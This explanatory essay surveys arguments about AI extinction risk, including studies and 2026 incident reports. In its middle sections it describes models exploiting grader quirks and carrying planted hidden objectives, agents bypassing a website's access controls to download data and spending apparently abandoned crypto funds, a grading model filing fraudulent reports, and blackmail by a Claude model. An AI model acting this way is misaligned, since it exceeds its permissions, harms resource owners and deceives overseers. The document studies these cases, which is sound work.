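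Anthropic said that the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is the best answer to the libertarian argument about state power. A statute could limit oversight to a handful of the most capable systems and to named dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It could require officials to give written reasons by a deadline, allow companies to appeal to a judge, and forbid officials to consider the opinions of a model or its maker. None of the government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 would have met these conditions.

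How well this answer works depends on what the AI safety field wants the state to do. Mandatory tests, outside audits and reports of serious incidents require about as much power as governments already have over aircraft. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would require far more, because governments would have to track advanced chips, inspect data centres and stop foreign projects. Whoever controlled the supply of computing power would have great influence over most of the economy, and an appeals procedure would not make that influence small. Someone might still accept this to prevent extinction, but it should count as a major drawback.

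The Washington ruling also shows the risk of relying too much on procedure, since judges often defer to the executive on national security. So the argument about state power succeeds against the Sanders-Casar bill and remains a strong objection to any global ban, but it fails against testing and auditing, because the current alternative is for officials to improvise.

### Accelerationism

Marc Andreessen is often grouped with the libertarians, but his position differs from theirs. In "Why AI Will Save the World," published in 2023 on the website of his investment firm, a16z, he describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. This assumes what he needs to prove, since the dispute is about whether people will keep control.

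Supporters of limited government want to restrain officials, whether that leads to more AI or less, while accelerationists want more AI sooner. Some accelerationists call themselves "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Andreessen opposes rules that slow companies down, but he also wants the American government to work with industry and scientists so that the United States dominates AI worldwide. A consistent libertarian would distrust that partnership as much as a department of AI.

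Later that year, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen wrote that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. This takes the sensible point about the victims of delay much too far. Libertarians usually distinguish harming people from failing to help them, so most of them do not call it murder when a rich man keeps money that could have saved lives. And if causing deaths through delay were murder, recklessly building a machine that killed everyone would be a much worse crime.

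### Libertarians who take catastrophe seriously

Dean Ball calls himself a classical liberal and says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which favours leaving companies alone. But in *Let's talk about AI x-risk*, he says that his answers to questions about the possibility of extinction guide his thinking about AI policy. In 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration, published an article calling for guardrails against catastrophic risk. Some of his accelerationist allies denounced him as a turncoat, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*.

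Compact's article notes that some people in the industry expect the first superintelligence to give its owner control of the world. If they are right, leaving AI companies alone could produce the tyranny that libertarians oppose. Ball replied that he does not think a single world power is likely, and that the Industrial Revolution is a better precedent. It remade people's lives without their consent and turned out well in the end, though he thinks a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

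Libertarian philosophy has room for concern about AI risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended a state that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. But he also thought that people may forbid an activity that puts others at risk, such as driving by an epileptic, if the danger is great enough and they compensate the person for the disadvantage. Someone who accepts this cannot object in principle to a law against building a machine with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, though they may well dispute that estimate.

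## Is the extinction argument speculation without evidence?

People in every political camp dispute estimates like Hubinger's. Some think language models lack the abilities that the extinction argument depends on. Others think software cannot have goals of its own, or that Yudkowsky and his allies could explain away any evidence. The strength of these objections does not depend on whether a socialist or a libertarian makes them.

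### Stochastic parrots

The "stochastic parrots" paper of 2021 got its name from the claim that language models combine words by statistics, "without any reference to meaning". It deals mostly with energy use, biased training data and readers who mistake fluent text for thought. It makes few forecasts about what bigger models could do.

Bender had made a bolder argument a year earlier. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. When a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller also gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got wrong answers. They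 argued that no model that learns only from text could do the sum. GPT-3, which learned only from text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly that same year.

In 2026, AI did far more than arithmetic. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for many results about how hard problems are to solve. In software, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

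Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. This matters because Bender and her co-authors argued that readers supply the meaning they find in a model's output. A proof checker adds no meaning of its own and rejects a proof if any step fails to follow, however fluent the text is.

So the claim that language models cannot do such work is false. Bender's defenders can answer that current models are no longer the kind she and Koller discussed, since developers also train them on images and reward them for correct answers in mathematics and code. That may save the philosophical argument, but it gives no reason to worry less about AI, because the models companies sell have this extra training.

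The proofs don't settle whether the models understand anything. Bender and Koller used "meaning" for a connection between words and something outside language, so someone could consistently believe that the system that refuted the hypothesis understood none of it. But a chess engine doesn't know what a king is and still beats every human player. The extinction argument is about what systems can do, so it doesn't depend on Bender being wrong about understanding.

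A better objection is that AI is unreliable. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) warns that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. A model can prove a theorem and still misread a patient's chart. Errors also make a long secret plan harder to carry out. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has only about a 36 percent chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. But it may notice some of its mistakes and try again, and developers are working hard to make agents more reliable.

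Unreliable systems can also be dangerous. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), Gary Marcus argued that a mediocre system could do great harm if enough people used it and gave it enough power. He rejects the idea that superintelligence is close, but he does not conclude that there is little to worry about.

### Goals without a mind

Richard Seymour disputes the second step of the loss-of-control argument, that training makes systems pursue goals. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), he argues that a language model is a fixed function that a computer runs repeatedly, with no inner life and no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers who say that a model "wants" something are taking what philosophers call the intentional stance. They treat the model as if it had aims because this predicts its behaviour well in the situations they have tested.

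If so, the "goal" is only a description of what the system regularly does. Seymour complains that the extinction argument treats this description as the cause of further goals, such as staying switched on, resisting changes and gathering resources, when a description cannot give rise to goals.

He is right that the score a model earns in training is not automatically the model's goal. Some AI safety researchers make the same point, as Alex Turner did in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). But the thermostat example doesn't suit his argument. If someone turns the dial from 18 degrees to 22, the room gets warmer, and if someone then opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. The setting is a physical state of the device that helps determine what the boiler does, even though the thermostat has no inner life.

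Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to get high scores from an automated grader, even where the grader's scoring was mistaken. Training documents described several dozen supposed quirks of such graders, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit only some of these quirks, but it exploited others as well. We could have predicted this by assuming the model had an internal state that amounts to "do what the grader scores highly", but not by summarizing its past behavior.

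Further goals are also easy to explain, because they can be steps toward the original one. A satnav directing a car to the airport first has to get it to the ring road, and if the ring road is closed, it finds another route. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that behaved rather like this. When a government website refused its request for data on hospital beds, it got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical, but it went ahead.

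It makes no difference to the website's owner whether the agent really wanted anything. The danger depends on the system pursuing an outcome persistently, finding another route when people block one. An agent can do this without any change to the underlying model, because it can save its plans in notes and files and read them later.

Seymour's argument still has some force against confident extrapolation. If we say a system has a goal because that predicts its behavior in tests, we have less reason to rely on that goal in untested situations. The agent that took the hospital data persisted at a task people had given it, which doesn't show that it would resist shutdown a month later while doing something else. To take over, an AI would need aims that last a long time and hold across many tasks, and probably across many copies of itself.

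Anthropic treats this as an empirical question. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* separately assesses "pervasive" misalignment and "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation, since being clever does not make anyone want to conquer the world. Bostrom agrees that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. But in the five steps, a system's goals come from its training and from what customers will pay for, not from its intelligence.

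### Could any evidence count against it?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the third objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They ask for a theory that makes predictions about today's weaker systems, rather than for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they say Yudkowsky and Soares's book explains away what those systems do. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to sound friendly, so its friendliness is weak evidence about its motives. Barnett and colleagues respond that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

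They also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can only alter genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns during life, while training adjusts every weight in the network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, which works fairly predictably. A child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will probably think so too.

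They also do not accept that humanity gets only one try. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not take over the world. During that period, developers could find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Upbringing is the better comparison, but it is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues think. In the coin experiment, the training procedure adjusted the agent's weights directly, and the agent still learned to go to a place, although its developers wanted it to find a coin. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, even if the developers don't want it. Bengio suspects that this happened at OpenAI. In an essay that Forlini quotes, he argues that when a scoring program fails to detect an agent's cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely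 next time.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of real misbehaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including a Claude model blackmailing people and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is distinctly human, and the Grok example supports them, since Grok named itself after a human. But a reader of their essay replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

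Another reader answered that many arguments about AI risk are logical, not empirical, because some dangerous behaviour will appear only in very capable systems. The reader also complained that people dismiss laboratory demonstrations of such behaviour as artificial. This is a reasonable defence of theory, but a logical argument still depends on its premises being true. One premise is that training gives models lasting aims that nobody intended, and researchers can test that.

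A misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so the good behaviour of today's chatbots supports Barnett and colleagues' optimism no more than it supports Yudkowsky's pessimism. But people who think today's evidence hardly bears on the question should be less confident than Yudkowsky is. Soares is nearly as sure, and puts the odds of doom "above 95 percent", according to Arc magazine.

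Hubinger's position shows that little of the disagreement is about existing chatbots. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted in November 2025 under the name evhub, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he might trust the considered values of one Claude model over those of an average person. He was still very worried about later models.

Some warnings are specific enough to be proved wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has one ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker quotes the passage with some disbelief in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Such a detailed story is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, but readers in 2031 will be able to check it.

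The broader argument doesn't predict when extinction would happen, so the most we can do is test its premises. The following observations should change an open-minded person's estimate of the risk.

| Question | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Do unwanted aims spread? | A model pursues the same unwanted aim in unrelated tasks | Misbehaviour stays in the kinds of task where training rewarded it |
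| What happens as models improve? | Stronger models break rules more often or hide it better | Stronger models break fewer rules, even when they cannot tell that they are in a test |
| Can auditors find hidden aims? | Auditors miss aims that colleagues planted | Auditors keep finding planted aims as models get stronger |
| Do corrections last? | Models behave well only when they detect monitoring | Corrections hold in situations that training did not cover |
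| How much time is there? | Capabilities grow faster than people can test them | Progress slows enough for testing to keep up |

Marks and colleagues tried the third test on their grader-pleasing model. Three of four teams found the planted aim, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. This is encouraging, but only for auditors who have good access to a model and only if it is no harder to interpret than that one.

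### Misbehaviour and audits in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI models. According to Forlini, the earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October, with most in May or June. In one case, a model found publicly available details of a cryptocurrency wallet and used them to make an unauthorised payment. In its written reasoning, the model asked whether it had permission, then called the funds "effectively abandoned". In another case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

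These cases refute the claim that misalignment is purely hypothetical. But the agents that took the hospital data and spent the cryptocurrency were trying to finish a task, which is very different from planning to disempower humanity. A list of 19 cases also doesn't show how common such behaviour is. To estimate that, we would need to know how many times OpenAI ran its models and how many cases it missed.

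The cases also provide evidence on whether trial and error works as well as Barnett and colleagues believe. OpenAI responded by cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and by monitoring more of the models' activity. But it did not learn of three of the four June cases until August or September. Developers cannot fix problems they have not noticed, and with a more capable system they might have less time to notice them.

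Companies also assess their own models. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the document, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

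In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

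Jurkovic and his co-authors worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions during publication. The criticism in the review makes this easy to believe.

METR's reassurance may not last. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, each improvement weakens the case that they are safe. In November, METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model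 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Better tests would help, but few exist. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and says even that is generous. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on such tests. METR's pilot assessment of the risk from agents inside four big developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, took place only in early 2026. Critics who call the evidence thin are right, but thin evidence does not show that the danger is small.

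### Where does 10 percent come from?

The largest survey of experts is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2023 they wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, or about 15 percent. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more.

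Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers a narrower question, about the chance of the same outcome happening because humans fail to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, higher than the median for the broader question. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so these answers are not precise measurements. The 85 percent who did not reply might also be more or less worried than those who did.

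Experienced forecasters gave much lower figures. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The participants debated for months and had incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. They were recruited rather than randomly sampled, so the study has no response rate to compare with the first survey's. Both surveys predate the proofs and misbehaving agents of 2026.

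Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters and tracking objects in orbit. They conclude that an asteroid a kilometre wide hits the earth roughly once every half a million years. Nobody can do this for AI, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. A 10 percent estimate of the risk from AI therefore reflects how strongly someone expects a disaster, given everything they know, rather than how often disasters have happened.

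People sometimes build such a figure from smaller judgements. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines one method, which comes from the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. They describe four ways humanity might survive. AI might stop improving for technical reasons, people might ban the dangerous research, the most powerful systems might turn out to have harmless goals, or people might manage to detect and stop the harmful ones. There is a catastrophe only if all four layers fail:

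P(doom) = P(no technical limit) × P(no ban, given no limit) × P(harmful goals, given no limit or ban) × P(oversight fails, given all of that)

If each of the four layers has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6 percent. A pessimist who gives each failure an 80 percent chance gets 41 percent, and an optimist who gives each 20 percent gets 0.16 percent. The pessimist's total is 256 times the optimist's, although neither is certain about any single layer. This explains much of the gap between Yudkowsky's estimate and the superforecasters'.

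The word "given" also matters, because the four failures are connected. A system that has harmful goals because it fooled its developers will probably be good at fooling its overseers as well, which makes the last failure more likely. Anyone who estimates the four separately will probably get too low a total.

A judgement can still be worth acting on. In 2011, American intelligence analysts gave the president estimates between 40 and 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Pakistan. They could not base these estimates on repeated trials, but the president had to decide anyway. Hubinger's figure is useful in the same limited way. We learn from it that a well-informed person thinks humanity will probably survive and is frightened all the same. Alexander's figures, which Pinker puts between one in five and one in three, show that another well-informed person is more frightened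 still. It would be silly to argue over the exact percentage.

### Framing and pace

The science writer Philip Ball thinks arguing about the numbers misses the point. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he objects to the framing, in which brilliant men build something nobody else can understand and then tell the rest of us how dangerous it is. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complains that journalists assume the builders must know best.

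She should have asked how Hinton would arrive at such a figure. Knowing how to train a neural network helps someone judge whether a system will have harmful goals, but it helps much less in judging whether governments will ban the research. So Ball is right that AI researchers have no special authority over the whole estimate. But a badly framed estimate isn't necessarily too high, and outsiders who reject the experts' numbers still have to make the same judgements.

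In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think people and organisations will set the pace at which AI changes society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

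This fits much of the evidence from 2026. A computer can check a proof or test a program, so developers can reward an AI's successes millions of times. They can't do that for running a government department or winning over a hostile population, and an AI that wanted to take over might need to be good at both. But success at breaking into a computer is also easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or does not. Some of the most dangerous skills are therefore among those at which AI is improving fastest.

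Kapoor and his co-authors call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital with secure computers and a way to keep treating patients when they fail is better protected against both criminals and AI agents that attack it without being told to. Few hospitals could withstand the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but the agents that escaped OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 were much weaker, and better security might have stopped some of them.

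## Is talk of AI doom a form of marketing?

Many of the insiders who warn about AI's dangers work for companies that want to raise money, and critics in every political camp suspect that their warnings are advertising.

The charge that talk of AI doom is marketing can mean that insiders don't believe their own warnings, that the warnings make money for AI companies, or that outsiders should learn nothing from them. Each claim needs its own evidence.

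### From criti-hype to "doom trolling"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 blog post. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted in Richard Seymour's Jacobin article. Vinsel was mostly attacking academics and journalists, who he thought took companies' boasts about their products at face value and added only that the results would be terrible. For example, the technology critic Tristan Harris claimed in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* that designers' decisions would put unintended thoughts into two billion people's heads. Vinsel replied that Harris had no evidence that designers can do this on purpose, according to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*.

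Calling talk of AI doom a form of marketing doesn't mean accusing anyone of lying. Someone who exaggerates the power of Facebook's advertising helps Facebook by accident, because advertisers would love to buy what he describes.

In 2023 the target of the accusation shifted from critics to executives. In Techdirt, Nirit Weiss-Blatt collected frightening remarks by Sam Altman, including one that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us", and concluded that "the paranoia is the marketing". The article also quoted Brian Merchant, who wrote that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* used Vinsel's term to make the same accusation.

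Articles from 2026 disagree about how deliberate this is. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new by talking about future catastrophes to make present harms look small. He calls this duplicitous but doubts that they planned it at a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it.

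Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls AI companies' warnings of doom "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he argues that if the companies believe their products might destroy humanity, they should stop at once and do everything they can to stop the other laboratories. If they don't believe it, he argues, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Michael Serazio and Seymour make more modest accusations. Serazio thinks the warnings work as a sales pitch "intentional or not". Seymour says in Jacobin that he does not doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, or of Evan Hubinger, who still works there. So evidence that insiders are sincere would count against Newport's second alternative but not against Serazio's or Seymour's argument.

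### Do they believe it?

The companies did not invent the warning. Yudkowsky was writing about how to make a superhuman machine friendly in 2001, nine years before DeepMind's founding. In February 2015, ten months before the launch of OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He did not make up this belief to sell ChatGPT, though an executive could still have kept repeating an old belief because it turned out to be useful.

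Some of the people who warn of AI doom have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, as Garrison Lovely recounts in Jacobin. Yoshua Bengio stayed at a university when many of his colleagues joined technology companies. Both men get attention from their warnings, and Bengio raises money for research into safer AI, but neither needs customers to believe that a chatbot is all-powerful. Safety nonprofits are less independent of the industry, because much of the money they hope for depends on two AI companies going public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

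Other technology executives have said the opposite for years. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk over in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

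If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, these men would probably have joined in. But they ran profitable businesses, and a start-up that loses money has more reason to promise investors something enormous. The contrast has also faded since then, because the chief scientist of Meta AI signed the employees' letter of July 2026.

Musk is the best example for anyone who thinks the warnings are insincere. He signed the March 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause, having registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium observed one. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls such statements by Musk and Altman "politics masked as predictions".

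Still, people can sincerely fear a technology and build it anyway, because they may believe that a more careless rival will build it if they don't. Seymour describes this reasoning in Jacobin, but Newport's dilemma leaves it out. Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Ford could solve its problem by recalling its trucks. But if Anthropic closed, its former staff would still face the same danger as everyone else from a superintelligence built by OpenAI.

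The argument that somebody worse would otherwise build AI is coherent, but that doesn't make it admirable. It also lets ambitious engineers do what they would like to do anyway, for very high salaries. People who benefit from a belief are bad at testing it, and this kind of argument has excused a lot of bad behaviour. Someone who really believed it should also want a law that stopped both their own company and its rivals, so how companies respond when legislators propose one is a better test of their sincerity than their essays.

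### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

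Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of Jacob Coxon before his posts. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) quotes a former colleague calling him a "normal researcher", aware of the risks but never especially vocal about them. He had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a schoolboy in Oxford, years before he worked in AI. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and 169 million by 13 September. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo puts this at 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, which was a big story in 2024.

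*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Coxon's argument that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under. Coxon did not say the work was fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thinks private companies should not be making this decision on their own.

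The next day Coxon told Axios about his shares. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their equity, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owns equity in OpenAI, though.

The sacrifice may have been large. His shares would have started to vest in early November, and Anthropic went public on 19 November. He could not have known the price, but he knew a sale was coming because both companies were openly preparing for one. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and presumably kept their vested stock, as Mills notes. Daniel Kokotajlo was an exception. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to give up about $1.7 million in shares to be free to criticise the company, though OpenAI let him keep them after a public outcry.

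Coxon's remaining OpenAI shares give sceptics some reason to suspect a financial motive, because the shares would gain value if frightening talk made AI in general look powerful. But he accused OpenAI by name of recklessness, and Senator Sanders immediately used his posts to argue for a ban on superintelligence, which would presumably make those shares worth much less. It therefore seems unlikely that he was trying to raise the share price.

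The political scientist Dave Karpf gives a more plausible reason to be less impressed by Coxon's resignation in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He expected Coxon to find another well-paid job within a week, this time in AI safety. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, though a job at a safety nonprofit might not break that promise. Karpf's point is fair but limited. Resigning made Coxon famous and did not ruin him, but it did cost him money.

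His account was also more moderate than the headlines, which suggests that he was not inventing a scandal. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later, and he thought the company had at times been excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon. Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not "clearly on track to" do so. Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

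Hubinger's post is harder to interpret than Coxon's, because Hubinger kept his job. Seymour describes it in Jacobin as a statement that the company sanctioned or even approved. If so, ten weeks before asking the public to buy its shares, Anthropic approved an announcement that it did not know how to make its main future product safe. This does little to make the product attractive, but it suits Anthropic's reputation. The company has presented itself as the responsible laboratory ever since its founders left OpenAI, and candour about danger is part of that image. A customer choosing between two chatbots might well prefer the one from the company that worries more about safety.

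So Hubinger's words could have helped Anthropic even if he meant them. But overall there is strong evidence that Coxon and many of his colleagues are sincere. Even Karpf, who compares their community to Scientology, says they believe what they are saying.

### The delayed training run

Companies can also show that they believe their own warnings by giving something up. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

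The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does everyone else's work.

Critics can reasonably say that a delay of two or three days will not save anyone. The delay is still some evidence of sincerity, because a company whose next model comes out six weeks late may lose customers to OpenAI, even if the world gains almost nothing. But it is much weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation, because Anthropic could have needed the six weeks for some ordinary reason and called them a safety measure, and outsiders have no good way to check.

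Amodei made the announcement eleven days after the share sale. If he had thought such an announcement would appeal to investors, he would have had more reason to make it before the sale.

### Fear and the founding of the laboratories

The case that fear of AI has brought commercial gain is strongest for the early years. According to Jacobin, fear of extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, told people that climate change would not kill everyone but AI could. In May 2015, Altman wrote to him that if human-level AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

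In its early years, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product. It competed with Google for some of the most expensive engineers in the world and could offer them a chance to save humanity. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave it $30 million. When Amodei and others left to found Anthropic in 2021, Jaan Tallinn led the first round of investment. Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, had been funding work to prevent AI catastrophe for about a decade.

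Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". If Altman is right, Yudkowsky played a large part in getting that development started.

This is criti-hype in Vinsel's sense, and its effects went far beyond a few flattering headlines. But it depended on people believing the warnings. Open Philanthropy did not expect a profit on its grant and would have had no reason to make it if it had thought the warnings were just marketing. Both sides can cite Altman's 2015 remark, quoted in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but in the meantime "there will be great ...".

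### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

People who call the warnings marketing often cite models that companies declared too dangerous to release. Two such cases, seven years apart, had very different outcomes. Amodei was involved in both, first as a co-author of the GPT-2 paper at OpenAI and later as head of Anthropic.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam, but it didn't mention extinction. It withheld the full model and published a much smaller version. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and newspapers joked about an AI that was too dangerous to release.

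OpenAI then published larger versions in stages. In August two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, and in November OpenAI released the original, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, partly because its writing tended to wander off the subject. OpenAI's worry proved right later, when scammers and propagandists began using better language models.

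In July 2019, between the warning and the full release, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. An internal email that came out in an American antitrust case against Google suggests that fear of a competitor prompted the investment, rather than the warning's effect as marketing. In June, Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote to Nadella that he had become "very, very worried" as he looked into how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models.

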